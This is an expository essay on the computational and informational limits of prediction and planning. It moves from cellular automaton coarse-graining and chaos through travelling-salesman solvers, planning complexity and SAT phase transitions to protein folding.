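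Rule 146 is a small case one can check by hand. A cell turns black if it and its neighbours are 001, 100 or 111, and otherwise turns white. The resulting pattern looks random. Israeli and Goldenfeld used blocks of three and counted a block as black only if all three cells were black.

A cell turns black only if its neighbourhood reads 001, 100 or 111, where 1 is black. Suppose three neighbouring cells are black after a step. Their neighbourhoods overlap, so if the leftmost reads 001, the next must begin with 01, and none of the three does. If the leftmost reads 100, the next must be 001, which again leaves no option for the third. If the leftmost reads 111, the others must too. Three black cells can therefore come only from five black cells in the row above, those five from seven, and those seven from nine. So a block of three cells is all black after three steps exactly when it and both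 neighbouring blocks were all black before. This is Rule 128, under which black regions shrink steadily from both ends.

An agent can now answer some questions about Rule 146 without running it. A run of black cells loses one cell at each end per step, so a run three cells wide can exist after a million steps only if the starting row had a run of at least 2,000,003. But the coarse rule gives no information about the random-looking detail. In a random row of a million cells, the longest black run is only about twenty cells, so the coarse picture turns entirely white within about ten steps and stays white, and few agents would find that exact prediction useful.

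The traffic model Rule 184 has a more useful coarse version. Each black cell is a car that moves one place to the right if that place is free. In *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006), Israeli and Goldenfeld mapped pairs of cells to three colours according to whether they held no cars, one or two. The colours correspond roughly to empty road, flowing traffic and jams, so the coarse version keeps the information about jams that a driver cares about and drops the exact position of every car.

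Israeli and Goldenfeld found a coarse version for 240 of the 256 rules, and the 2006 paper gives the same count. The sixteen exceptions are Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, with their mirror images and the versions with black and white exchanged. They tried every mapping onto two colours for blocks of up to four cells (65,534 mappings for blocks of four). They also searched larger blocks for mappings that merge as few block patterns as possible. They suspect, but don't know, that they failed on the sixteen rules for lack of computing power.

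Israeli and Goldenfeld's most striking example is Rule 110, because it is universal. No row of cells can produce the block 01010 under this rule, so the block can appear only in the starting row. If 01010 counts as black and every other block of five as white, the coarse picture follows Rule 0, turning white after one coarse step and staying white. They call this prediction trivial. They call Rule 110 irreducible because it is universal, which is a looser use of the word than Zwirn's.

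A less trivial case is Albert and Culik's universal automaton, which has fourteen cell states and a rule that is only partly specified. Israeli and Goldenfeld completed the rule by leaving the cell unchanged in every unspecified case. They could then map pairs of cells to single cells of a four-state automaton in which nothing ever changes. This coarse version correctly tracks three kinds of persistent structure and leaves out the complicated activity around them.

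The 240 successes are weaker evidence of predictability than they first seem. In their 2006 paper, Israeli and Goldenfeld tested thousands of random rules for blocks that, like 01010 in Rule 110, disappear for good. As the blocks got larger, the share of rules with at least one such block approached 100%. Almost every automaton therefore has some coarse version, even if it is only Rule 0. The rule also determines which mappings work, so an agent can't freely choose which features to predict. The experiments show that irreducibility doesn't imply unpredictability in general, but they don't show that the features an agent needs will usually be predictable.

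### Chaos uses up the measurements

A system is *chaotic* if tiny differences in its starting state grow exponentially. Long-range prediction then fails for a different reason, which is easiest to see in the *doubling map*. Take a number between 0 and 1, double it, and drop the whole-number part:

$$x_{n+1} = 2x_n \bmod 1$$

In binary notation, doubling moves every digit one place to the left, just as multiplying by ten does in decimal. Each step then removes the leading digit, so if the starting value is 0.1011…, the next values are 0.011… and 0.11…. To know whether the value after n steps is above or below one half, the agent needs digit n + 1 of the starting value.

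An instrument accurate to about one part in a million gives the agent twenty binary digits. Each step of the forecast uses one digit, so after twenty steps the agent can only guess which half the value is in. An instrument a thousand times more accurate extends the forecast by about ten steps, because each further step requires twice the precision.

The doubling map takes very little computation. If the agent knows that the starting value is exactly one tenth, the values run 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 0.6 and then repeat. Four divides a trillion, so the trillionth value is 0.6. The map is chaotic but easily reducible. If the agent knows only twenty digits of the starting value, finding the state at step fifty is an information-limited problem. Rule 30 from a single black cell is the opposite case, because the agent knows the start completely and lacks only the computation.

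Chaotic systems also have some predictable features. For almost every starting value, the doubling map spends half its time above one half in the long run. An agent can still forecast that share when it can no longer predict the individual values.

Weather forecasters face both obstacles, since they need a great deal of computing and start from incomplete, slightly wrong measurements of the atmosphere. Learned weather models, trained on past records, can produce a forecast with much less computing than models that solve the physical equations step by step. But reducing the computing doesn't make the measurements more complete or accurate. A learned model can extend the useful range of a forecast only to the extent that errors in the older model, rather than errors in the measurements, were limiting it.

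Forecasts of Arctic sea ice show that this room for improvement can exist. In *Adversarial dynamical systems characterize when data-driven learning succeeds or fails*, Colbrook, Mezić and Stepanenko (2024) trained a forecasting model on satellite records in under a second on a laptop. Training IceNet, a deep-learning model for the same task, took more than a day on a graphics processor. In forecasts of which areas would be open water between 2012 and 2020, the new model was more accurate at lead times of two to six months than both IceNet and SEAS5, a physical model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. It also stayed accurate at longer lead times, so the older models can't have reached the limit that chaos sets. Colbrook and colleagues add that atmospheric chaos and noisy observations would still limit predictions even if the method's own error shrank towards zero.

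### Questions that no finite computation settles

An agent can compute row 1,000,000 of Rule 30 in at most a million steps. Some questions about simple systems have no such limit on the number of steps. For example, an agent might ask whether a pattern in the Game of Life will ever die out completely. If the pattern does die out, the agent can find out by running it, but otherwise the agent may run it for ever without being able to rule out that it will die out later. Zwirn notes that this question is *undecidable*, which means that no algorithm answers it correctly for every starting pattern.

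The halting problem is also undecidable. The proof works like that of the time hierarchy theorem, using a program that does the opposite of whatever a supposed halting test predicts for it. Because the Game of Life is universal, some questions about its patterns are undecidable too.

The difference between "irreducible" and "undecidable" matters to a bounded agent, though Israeli and Goldenfeld use the words interchangeably in their 2006 paper. Irreducibility concerns how much computation it takes to reach an answer that is certain to come, such as the state at step n. Undecidable questions are about an unlimited future, and nobody can say in advance how much computation they will take. For example, the rule and the starting pattern fix whether a pattern in the Game of Life dies out, so the problem is computation-limited, but even an agent that could run any finite number of steps instantly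 would not be guaranteed an answer.

Undecidability also applies to a problem as a whole rather than to each case. In the Game of Life, a square of four live cells never changes, so it is easy to prove that it survives. But no algorithm can determine, for every starting pattern, whether it will eventually die out. The answer would give very little detail about the pattern, so this is another exception to the hope that rough questions are easy.

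So far the agent has known the rule. Colbrook and colleagues study what happens when it doesn't and has to learn from observations, each of which records a state x and the next state F(x). They use the *Koopman operator* K, which turns any measurement g of the present state into the same measurement one step later:

$$(Kg)(x) = g(F(x))$$

This operator is linear even if F is not, so researchers can analyse it through its *spectrum*, a set of complex numbers that describes how measurements oscillate, grow or decay. They must find the spectrum from the observations.

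Colbrook and colleagues prove that, even with unlimited accurate data, no algorithm can find the correct spectrum for every system in certain ordinary-looking classes. One such class contains the continuous, reversible, area-preserving maps of a disk. For any algorithm, there is a map in this class on which its answers do not converge to the correct spectrum as it receives more data. If the algorithm makes random choices, there is a map on which its chance of success is at most 50%.

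The proof constructs such a map for each algorithm. At any stage the algorithm has read only finitely many observations, so one can alter the map between the observed points to give it a very different spectrum while still fitting all of them. If the algorithm's answers move towards the new spectrum as it reads more observations, one alters the map again, inside a smaller disk. The alterations converge to a single map on which the algorithm's answers keep oscillating.

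The complete, infinite data would determine the spectrum, but no finite part of them does. The agent therefore lacks information at every moment, and a faster computer would not help. The theorem holds even for idealised machines that compute with exact real numbers.

Extra knowledge about the system helps. Colbrook and colleagues give an algorithm that converges and reports bounds on its own error if the agent knows that the system preserves volume and has a bound on how far apart one step can carry nearby states. Without either piece of knowledge, a method still exists for all continuous systems, but it needs three successive limits. The agent would have to take the number of observations to infinity, then take the number of quantities it measures to infinity, and then shrink a tolerance to zero, and no real agent can complete even one of these limits.

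The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists reveal limits of AI* gives a stronger version of the result, in which the hardest problems remain unsolvable even with infinite data and the best possible outcome is no better than guessing. The method with three limits contradicts the first claim for the spectra in the paper. The second claim is a misreading of the 50%, which is an upper bound on an algorithm's chance of converging when run on the map built to defeat it, not a typical success rate. An algorithm that fails on that map may work well on the system an agent faces.

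## Planning and other problems of exponential search

An agent looking for the shortest route through forty towns has many choices to make, unlike one running Rule 30 for a million steps, where each row determines the next. It knows every distance, its starting point and its goal, and it can work out the length of any one route in a minute or two. But the number of possible routes grows so fast with the number of towns that it can't try them all. Many planning, scheduling and design problems are like this, and they make up the other large part of the middle ground.

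Search is easier than irreducible simulation in two ways. An agent can check a claimed tour of under 900 kilometres by adding up forty distances, whereas checking a simulation's result means repeating the whole run. Many processors can also share the search. Both advantages have exceptions, including some planning problems.

### Forty towns

Suppose the agent lives in one of the forty towns and wants the shortest tour that visits each of the others once and returns home. It has 39 choices for the first stop, 38 for the next, and so on, which gives 39 × 38 × … × 1 orders. This counts each tour twice, once in each direction, so there are about 10⁴⁶ different tours. At a billion tours a second, a machine would need about 3 × 10²⁹ years to check them all.

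*Dynamic programming*, which solves small parts of a problem and builds the larger solutions out of them, avoids most of this work. When the agent is partway round, the rest of the trip depends only on where it is and which towns remain. It could have visited the earlier towns in many orders, but only the shortest of these matters. Let D(S, j) be the length of the shortest path that starts at home, visits every town in the set S and ends at town j in that set, and let d(k, j) be the distance from k to j. If S contains more than one town, then

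$$D(S,j) = \min_{k \in S,\; k \neq j} \big[\, D(S \setminus \{j\},\, k) + d(k,j) \,\big].$$

Here k is the town the agent visits just before j. The agent fills in D for all sets of one town, then of two, and so on, and finally adds the trip home. With n towns there are at most 2ⁿ sets, n end towns for each set and n candidates for k, so the method takes at most about n² × 2ⁿ steps. Forty towns take about 1.8 × 10¹⁵ steps, or twenty days on the same machine, provided it can store about ten trillion intermediate lengths.

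Modern solvers are much faster still. The University of Waterloo's *More Tours of South Korea* gives the shortest walking tour of 383 Korean mountain peaks, which a desktop computer found and proved optimal in 0.88 seconds. The number of possible tours of those peaks has more than 800 digits. A tour of 2,141 bars in Daejeon took the same computer 67 seconds. It would easily solve a typical map of forty towns.

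The agent has the same data in each case, but the time falls from 10²⁹ years to twenty days to about a second. The number of tours, 10⁴⁶, therefore shows how long one bad method takes, not how hard the problem is. A pack of 52 cards has about 8 × 10⁶⁷ possible orders, but a child can sort one in a few minutes. William Cook, a mathematician at Waterloo who works on these tours, objects to a *Washington Post* claim that a laptop would need 1,000 years to find the best route between 22 cities. The figure is roughly right for a laptop that lists a billion tours a second, which would need about 800 years, but the best route can be found without listing every tour.

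Cook and his colleagues use a solver called Concorde, which starts from an easier problem. It gives each link between two towns a value from 0 to 1, including fractions, where 1 means the tour uses the link and 0 means it doesn't. The values of the links at each town must add up to two, since a traveller arrives once and leaves once. *Linear programming*, a standard technique for problems of this form, quickly finds the values with the smallest total length. Every tour obeys the same rules, so that total is a lower bound on the length of any tour. Concorde then adds rules that all tours obey but the current solution breaks, which raises the lower bound.

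An example with six towns shows how adding a rule can prove that a tour is the shortest. The towns form two groups of three, and the distance between two towns is 1 if they are in the same group and 10 if they are not. Two separate loops, one around each group, satisfy the rule that every town has two links, and their total length is 6. They aren't a tour, because a traveller couldn't get from one group to the other. Any tour crosses between the groups at least twice, so the solver adds this as a rule. A tour has six links, and at least two of them have length 10, so its length is at least 4 × 1 + 2 × 10 = 24. A tour of length 24 exists, so none of the sixty possible tours is shorter.

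With thousands of towns, the bound usually stops rising just short of the length of the best known tour. Concorde then splits the problem, for example into the tours that use a certain link and the tours that don't, and computes a bound for each part. If the bound for one part is no shorter than the best tour found so far, Concorde can discard all the tours in that part.

### Finding the shortest tour and proving it

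The largest road tour solved to proven optimality takes about 178 days to walk, according to the University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea*. Cook and his colleagues finished the computation in March 2025. The previous record, set in 2021, was a tour of 57,912 monuments in the Netherlands. A slightly larger problem of another kind, with 85,900 points on a computer chip, has had a proven solution since 2006.

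Finding the shortest Korean tour took far less time than proving it was the shortest. According to the University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation*, Keld Helsgaun, who writes the leading program for finding good tours quickly, found a tour 0.09% longer than the optimum within an hour of receiving the data. The next day he found the shortest possible tour, but nobody could be sure of that for another two months. The whole computation used about 44 years of processor time over three months, equivalent to running roughly 180 processors continuously.

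The number of stops also doesn't reliably predict this effort. Solving an earlier tour of 49,687 British pubs took about 250 years of processor time and involved 557,271 subproblems, compared with 2,121 for the Korean bars. Cook's team had changed its strategy between the two computations, and wondered whether it had also been lucky with the Korean map.

An agent that skips the proof of optimality runs a small risk. The University of Waterloo team describes how Helsgaun's first tour of the Dutch monuments seemed to be the shortest until Concorde, after 68 years of processor time, found one 131 metres shorter. Merging the two tours shortened the route by another 185 metres. Together, the two improvements are less than 0.002% of a route of some 20,000 kilometres, so most agents would have been right to stop at the first tour.

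Anyone can quickly verify that a tour is shorter than 900 kilometres, but no form of short proof is known to work in every case for the claim that no shorter tour exists. The first large computation of this kind, in 1954, covered 49 American cities and came with a proof that people could check by hand. For the 85,900 points on the chip, *Certification of an optimal TSP tour through 85,900 cities* (Applegate, Bixby and colleagues, 2009) provides a file of evidence and a program to check it. Finding the answer had taken over 136 years of processor time. Checking it was about two thousand times faster but still took 569 hours, or more than three weeks.

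### Planning when everything is known

A tour is a simple plan, since its length is fixed in advance and every stop is available from the start. In most planning, an action changes what the agent can do next. STRIPS, a planning language from the Stanford Research Institute, describes such problems with a list of *conditions*, each true or false, and a list of *operators*, which are the actions. An operator has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can use it, and postconditions, which it makes true or false. For example, the agent can move block C from block A to the table only if nothing is on C. Afterwards, C is on the table and nothing is on A.

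Bylander (1994) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* that deciding whether any plan reaches the goal is *PSPACE-complete*. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input, however long it takes. It includes all of NP, because a program can try candidate solutions one at a time, reusing the same memory. A PSPACE-complete problem is at least as hard as any other in the class, so it is also NP-hard. Most researchers assume that such problems are harder than those in NP, though nobody has proved even that PSPACE is larger than P.

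The memory bound can be proved by repeatedly halving the plan. With n conditions there are 2ⁿ possible states, and a plan never needs to visit the same state twice, so the shortest plan has fewer than 2ⁿ steps. To find out whether a plan of at most N steps leads from one state to another, a program can try every possible halfway state in turn and check whether each half can be completed in N/2 steps. It checks each half in the same way, until the pieces are single steps. For forty conditions, the program stores at most about forty halfway states at a time, although it may run for an extremely long time.

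Even the shortest plan can be exponentially long. In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves a stack of rings from one peg to another, one ring at a time, and may never put a larger ring on a smaller one. With forty rings, the shortest solution takes 2⁴⁰ − 1 moves, about 1.1 trillion. An agent can learn the method in an afternoon, but it can't check such a plan move by move in a reasonable time. Unlike a short tour, then, a STRIPS plan can't always be checked quickly.

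Bylander shows that planning is as hard as any problem in PSPACE by turning each step of a computer with limited memory into a few operators, so that a plan exists exactly when the computer accepts its input. A planning problem can therefore contain a long simulation in which only one move is useful at each point. The agent then has hardly any choices to explore, so dividing the search among a few machines speeds it up very little.

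Bylander's result holds even when the agent knows the starting state completely, every operator has a certain effect, and any plan that reaches the goal is acceptable. It also holds when each operator is limited to two positive preconditions and two postconditions. If no operator can make a true condition false, the shortest plan has at most as many steps as there are conditions, and the problem drops to NP-complete. The problem can be solved in polynomial time if, for instance, operators have no preconditions, or have only positive preconditions and a single postcondition. Bylander found these results discouraging for anyone who wants one program that can plan in every domain.

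Planning is much easier in the *blocks world*, a standard test for planning programs. It consists of a table and equal-sized cubes, and the agent moves one uncovered block at a time, either to the table or onto another uncovered block. A plan that puts every block on the table and then builds the required stacks from the bottom up always works. Gupta and Nau (1992) proved in *On the complexity of blocks-world planning* that finding a *shortest* plan is nevertheless NP-hard.

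The difficulty comes from what they call deadlocks. Suppose A is on B and C is on D, and the goal is to have A on D and C on B. A can't go to D until C has left, and C can't go to B until A has left, so one of them has to wait on the table. This takes three moves for two misplaced blocks. With many blocks, deadlocks overlap, and one block on the table may break several of them. If there are m blocks, of which q are already in their final positions, the shortest plan has

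$$m - q + r$$

moves, where r is the smallest number of extra moves that breaks all the deadlocks. Finding r is the hard part.

Gupta and Nau also give a procedure for avoiding it. The agent moves a block straight to its final position whenever it can, and if every available block is deadlocked, it puts any one of them on the table. Each misplaced block then moves at most twice, and any plan has to move it at least once, so the plan is at most twice as long as the shortest one. The procedure's running time grows only as the cube of the problem's size. An agent with 100 misplaced blocks can quickly find a plan of at most 200 moves, and knows that no plan has fewer than 100.

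### Planning what to find out

So far the agent has known the state of the world at every step, but a doctor usually doesn't. She can treat the patient now or order a test, and the result may lead her to order another. Researchers model such problems as *Markov decision processes*. At each step the agent chooses an action, the state changes with known probabilities, and the agent receives a reward that depends on the state and the action. The goal is to find a policy, a rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward.

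*The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) compares agents that observe the state completely, partly or not at all. The table applies its results to a problem with forty steps, ten states and two actions, in which the agent that observes partly receives one of two observations at each step.

| What the agent observes | What a policy for forty steps must specify | Finding the best policy |
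|---|---|---|
| The exact state | An action for each state at each step, 400 entries | P-complete |
| Nothing | One sequence of forty actions, out of about 10¹² | NP-complete |
| A clue to the state | An action for each possible record of clues, about 10¹² entries | PSPACE-complete |

With full observation, the agent can work backwards from the last step and fill in the 400 entries one by one. This takes polynomial time, but because the problem is P-complete, many processors probably can't shorten it drastically, as with Rule 110. If the agent gets only a clue at each step, the right action depends on everything it has observed so far. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis show that, most likely, no agent limited to polynomial time and memory at each step can act optimally in every such problem, even after unlimited computation beforehand.

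The doctor's choice of tests fits this model, so deciding which facts to gather can itself be intractable. Good's theorem shows that free evidence never lowers an agent's expectations, but it doesn't identify the best test to pay for. To value a first test correctly, the doctor has to work out what she would do after each result, including which test she would order next, and so on until the last test. This is easy for a single look under the cup, but forty tests with two results each have about 10¹² possible sequences of results. An agent that lacks information may therefore also lack the computing power to decide which information to gather.

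The proof assumes that the agent knows all the probabilities and that its policy can be any size, but a real doctor follows rules that fit in a handbook. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* shows that restricting the search to small policies lowers the complexity, but the problem is still hard. Even calculating the expected reward of one given small policy is complete for a class between NP and PSPACE, so the agent probably can't check quickly how good a proposed policy is.

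### Hard cases and typical cases

Bylander argues that intractable theories can't explain intelligence, because no intelligent creature has time for intractable computations. This follows only if the creature has to solve every case exactly, and he accepts methods that work in most cases when partial or approximate solutions are good enough. He also suggests studying average running times as a way around his own worst-case results.

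Many ordinary shortest-tour problems are easy to solve. *FloydNet* (2026) used the Concorde solver to compute 40 million optimal tours, for problems of 10 to 200 towns, as training data for a neural network. This took a little over a million processor-hours, an average of about a minute and a half per tour.

The most closely studied typical cases are random logical formulas. A formula in *3-SAT* has variables that can be true or false, and a list of clauses such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". Finding values that satisfy every clause is NP-complete. To make a random formula, researchers choose three variables at random for each clause and toss a coin for each variable to decide whether it appears in the clause as "true" or "false".

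The number of clauses per variable matters most. As this ratio rises past about 4.27, or 4,270 clauses for a thousand variables, large formulas change abruptly from nearly all having a solution to nearly none having one. *What makes a phase transition?* (2010) gives the usual estimate as 4.267, after an estimate of 4.15 in 1994, and reports that various algorithms take longest around this point. *Targeting Clause Type Distributions* (2026) uses 4.262. These figures come from simulation and from methods used in statistical physics. Mathematicians have proved that a sharp threshold exists for clauses with two variables, but for three it remains a conjecture.

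At two clauses per variable, a solver can guess values almost freely because most guesses leave some solution open. At ten, a few guesses usually lead to a contradiction, so the solver can abandon them early. Near 4.27, it may have to set a large share of the variables before detecting that an early guess was wrong. Just below this threshold, the remaining solutions are also hard to reach because they form a huge number of small, separate clusters.

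Counting possibilities is misleading here as well. A random assignment satisfies each clause with probability 7/8, so a formula with N variables and M clauses has on average

$$2^N \left(\tfrac{7}{8}\right)^M$$

solutions. For a thousand variables at the threshold, this is about 2¹⁷⁸, yet a good share of such formulas have no solution at all. A minority with enormous numbers of solutions pulls up the average.

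A sharp threshold doesn't by itself make problems hard. *Many Hard Examples in Exact Phase Transitions* notes that random formulas with two variables per clause have a threshold at exactly one clause per variable, yet a fast algorithm solves every one of them. Typical cases are also not always easier than the worst. *The Satisfiability Threshold for a Seemingly Intractable Random Constraint Satisfaction Problem* (2012) describes an NP-complete problem for which almost every large random case needs an exponentially long proof by *resolution*, the form of reasoning behind most solvers. An agent using a standard solver on such a problem should expect even ordinary cases to be hard.

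Formulas from industry are rarely random. An engineer who wants to know whether two circuit designs always give the same output can write the question as a formula with a million variables, and solvers often answer it quickly. Most of the variables stand for wires inside the circuit, whose values follow from a few others. In 2003 Ryan Williams, Carla Gomes and Bart Selman called a small set of variables a *backdoor* if setting them makes the rest of the problem easy. If twelve variables form a backdoor, the solver needs to try at most 2¹² = 4,096 combinations, however many variables the formula has. But the agent usually doesn't know in advance whether its problem has a small backdoor or which variables belong to it, so it often has to run the solver to find out how hard the problem is.

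### When a nearly right answer is cheap

Tabatabaei Ghomi's point about good approximate answers to NP-hard problems holds for road tours. The agent can use a fast algorithm to find the exact shortest network of roads connecting all forty towns. Removing one link from the shortest tour leaves a network that still connects every town, so the shortest network can't be longer than that tour. Walking each road of the network once in each direction visits every town and covers at most twice the length of the shortest tour. Skipping towns already visited never lengthens the walk, since the direct way between two towns is never longer than a detour.

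In practice, the results are far better than this guarantee. The University of Waterloo's *World TSP*, a map of about 1.9 million populated places, has no proven optimum, but the best known tour is at most 0.0471% longer than the shortest possible one. Linear programming gives a lower bound on the length of the shortest tour, so the agent can know this without finding that tour.

A guaranteed approximation depends on the rule about detours. Suppose instead that a link between two towns can have any price. Some pairs of the forty towns are joined by a road, which costs 1, and every other link costs a million. If a tour can be made entirely of roads, the cheapest tour costs 40. Otherwise, it costs more than a million. A fast method that always found a tour costing at most a thousand times the minimum would return one for 40,000 or less exactly when a tour by road exists. Deciding whether one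 exists is NP-complete when the number of towns can vary, and the same argument works for any fixed guarantee if the other links are priced high enough. With arbitrary prices, finding a tour within a fixed factor of the minimum is therefore as hard as finding the cheapest one.

An agent that tosses a coin to set each variable in a 3-SAT formula will satisfy seven eighths of the clauses on average, or about 374 out of 427, and this takes very little computation. Johan Håstad proved in 1997 that guaranteeing any fixed fraction above seven eighths is NP-hard in the worst case, even for formulas whose clauses can all be satisfied.

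The doctor with her tests is no better off. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* shows that for some versions of planning with partial observation, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a policy within a constant factor, or a constant amount, of the best. For other versions, such a method would exist only if complexity classes that most researchers believe to be different were the same. Fast methods may still do well on the patients she sees, but she would have to learn that from experience.

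## Protein folding, where data shortened the computation

A protein is a chain built from twenty kinds of amino acids, and most proteins work only once the chain has folded into the right shape. Biologists can easily read the order of the amino acids, called the protein's *sequence*, from DNA, but working out the shape from the sequence is much harder. An agent can simulate the folding step by step or search an enormous number of possible shapes, so folding seems to involve both irreducibility and intractability. In 2020, however, Google DeepMind's program AlphaFold 2, which relied on data that a simulation doesn't use, predicted most of the shapes in a blind test about as accurately as laboratories measure them.

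### Does the sequence fix the shape?

Experiments by the biochemist Christian Anfinsen made folding look computation-limited. He studied ribonuclease, an enzyme of 124 amino acids, eight of which bond to each other in pairs. These eight can pair up in 7 × 5 × 3 = 105 ways, only one of which gives the working enzyme. In *Principles that Govern the Folding of Protein Chains*, Anfinsen (1973) describes how his group let the pairs form at random in concentrated urea, which keeps the chain unfolded. The scrambled enzyme had about 1% of its normal activity. When the group removed the urea and added a small amount of a chemical that lets the bonds break and re-form, the mixture turned back into ordinary ribonuclease.

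Anfinsen concluded that a protein in its normal surroundings takes the shape that gives the whole system, protein and liquid together, the lowest free energy. Free energy is the quantity that falls when a change happens by itself at constant temperature and pressure. If he was right, an agent that knows the sequence, the surroundings and the laws of physics has all the facts it needs to work out the shape.

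Insulin is an exception. The cell makes it as one longer chain, which folds and forms its disulfide bonds before the cell cuts out the middle piece. An enzyme that reshuffles these bonds restores scrambled ribonuclease but scrambles finished insulin. An agent that knows only the two chains of the finished hormone may therefore be missing a fact about how the cell made them.

In *How to Fold Graciously* (1969), the molecular biologist Cyrus Levinthal argues that a protein's final shape doesn't have to be the one with the lowest energy; it only has to be stable enough to survive in a cell. He cites a mutant enzyme that would re-form only below 37°C but, once formed, was stable up to 90°C, so its final state depended on how it folded. In 1998, David Agard's laboratory found a more extreme case in a bacterial enzyme called alpha-lytic protease. Its working shape is less stable than the unfolded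 chain, and it would take about 1,800 years to fold without a helper segment that the cell later removes.

The sequence and the physics can determine the shape whether Anfinsen or Levinthal is right. The agent can search for the lowest-energy shape and ignore how the protein folds if Anfinsen is right, but it may have to simulate the folding if Levinthal is.

### Levinthal's puzzle

Levinthal counted 450 variable angles in a chain of 150 amino acids and about 10³⁰⁰ possible shapes, or between four and five settings per angle. He estimated that a protein that folds in a few seconds could try at most about 10⁸ shapes. Real proteins fold in microseconds to minutes. Karplus (1997) uses a smaller count of 10⁷⁰ shapes for 100 amino acids, but a random search at 10⁻¹¹ seconds per shape would still take about 10⁵² years.

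These figures, like the 10⁴⁶ tours of forty towns, measure a bad method. Levinthal suggested that short stretches of the chain quickly form stable local structures, which then guide the rest. Zwanzig, Szabo and Bagchi (1992), in *Levinthal's paradox*, showed with a simple model how small the guidance can be. Suppose a chain has 100 links, each with one right setting and two wrong ones. If all settings are equally likely, the whole chain is right about once in 3¹⁰⁰, or 5 × 10⁴⁷, random samples. Now give each wrong setting an extra energy of 3kT, where kT is the typical energy of random thermal motion. A wrong setting becomes e⁻³, or about 0.05, times as likely as the right one, and the share of samples in which the whole chain is right rises to

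$$\left(\frac{1}{1+2e^{-3}}\right)^{100} \approx \frac{1}{13{,}000}.$$

This calculation assumes that the best setting for each link doesn't depend on the others, so the links can settle separately and the chain doesn't have to try every combination. It leaves out conflicts between links, which would make the search hard.

Alexei Finkelstein and Azat Badretdinov estimated that a chain of n amino acids takes, at worst, very roughly e to the power n^(2/3) nanoseconds to fold, according to *A Firefly-Inspired Method for Protein Structure Prediction in Lattice Models*. That is about two seconds for 100 amino acids and 900 years for 300, though the second figure could be several thousand times too high or too low. The worst-case time grows fast, but less than exponentially. Many large proteins avoid such long folding times because sections of the chain fold separately.

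### What the hardness proofs leave out

Computer scientists have proved that folding is NP-hard in very simple models. In the best-known one, the chain is a string of 0s and 1s on a square grid, where the 1s stand for amino acids that avoid water. A fold scores a point for each pair of 1s that are neighbours on the grid but not along the chain. The string 1001 scores nothing if it lies straight and one point if it bends into a square. The problem is to find the fold with the highest score.

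In *On the Complexity of Protein Folding* (1998), Crescenzi, Goldman and colleagues proved that this problem is NP-complete. Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton had proved the same for a three-dimensional grid a few months earlier. The two-dimensional proof turns a road map into a string, giving each town a code of 0s and 1s. With forty towns, two codes differ in 140 places if a road joins the towns and in 160 if not. In the best fold, the stretches of the chain that carry these codes lie side by side, and each mismatch between neighbouring stretches lowers the score. A fold with few enough mismatches exists exactly when some route along the roads visits every town once. We could therefore use a fast folding method to determine quickly whether such a route exists.

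The proof concerns the hardest strings, and those it constructs look nothing like proteins. For forty towns it needs about 5 × 10²⁴ planks, while a typical protein has a few hundred amino acids. Smaller hard strings may well exist, but the theorem doesn't imply that natural sequences are among them. More realistic physics does not remove the difficulty, since *Computational Complexity of a Problem in Molecular-Structure Prediction* shows that minimising molecular energy is NP-hard in several more general forms.

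Approximation helps less with protein folding than with road tours. William Hart and Sorin Istrail found a fast method for the grid model that guarantees three eighths of the best possible score, but a fold with three eighths of the right contacts could still have the wrong shape. *Spatial codes and the hardness of string folding problems* shows that, in a related model, even getting within some fixed factor of the best score is NP-hard.

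It seems to me that the strongest reason not to apply these theorems directly is that the molecule has to find its shape too.

If a sequence's lowest-energy shape is extremely hard to find, the chain will probably get stuck in other shapes, and biologists will have no lowest-energy structure to predict. Levinthal thought that a random sequence of 150 amino acids probably has no unique fold.

### Simulating, measuring and learning

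A *molecular dynamics* simulation calculates the force on every atom, moves the atoms forward by about two femtoseconds (2 × 10⁻¹⁵ seconds), and repeats. Simulating one millisecond takes about 5 × 10¹¹ steps, each of which depends on the result of the one before. In 1993, Fraenkel estimated that simulating one nanosecond took about 150 hours on a mainframe. At that rate, a protein that folds in a second would take 17 million years to simulate.

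D. E. Shaw Research built a supercomputer, Anton, for this one task. In *Atomic-Level Characterization of the Structural Dynamics of Proteins*, Shaw, Maragakis and colleagues (2010) explain that earlier simulations were too short to capture many important changes in proteins. Anton's designers reported that it could simulate about 16 microseconds a day for a system of some 24,000 atoms, so it could reach a millisecond in about two months. John Jumper, who later led the work on AlphaFold 2, was a co-author of the 2010 paper.

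In *How Fast-Folding Proteins Fold*, Lindorff-Larsen and his colleagues (2011) simulated twelve small proteins of 10 to 80 amino acids on Anton. The runs covered about eight milliseconds of simulated time in total, or roughly 500 days of machine time at the speed above, and the proteins folded or unfolded more than 400 times. For eight of the twelve, the typical folded shape was within 2 ångströms of the measured one. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, about the width of an atom. The simulations also recorded how the proteins folded, and nine of the eleven that the group could analyse for this followed essentially one route.

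The formula for the forces is an approximation. One protein the group planned to study unfolded in simulation, so they used a close relative instead. The three largest errors were all in proteins made of three helices, which Lindorff-Larsen takes as a possible sign of a small fault in the formula. Correcting such a fault would require better knowledge of the forces, rather than a faster computer.

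Parallel computing can help when the agent wants only the folding rate. A small protein may spend nearly all its time waiting for a chance movement, then fold very quickly. If folding takes ten microseconds on average, a 20-nanosecond run has about a 0.2% chance of capturing it, but 35,000 such runs should capture around seventy foldings. Snow, Nguyen and colleagues (2002) used many separate computers to produce tens of thousands of runs of 5 to 20 nanoseconds for variants of a small designed protein. Their predictions agreed closely with laboratory measurements. The method works only if the folding movement fits within a short run.

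A laboratory can measure a protein's structure instead of computing it, because the protein in the test tube has already folded. Researchers purify the protein, often crystallize it, and work out where its atoms are from how the crystals scatter X-rays. This can take months or years. The Protein Data Bank, the public archive of structures, has estimated the average cost of replacing a structure at about $100,000.

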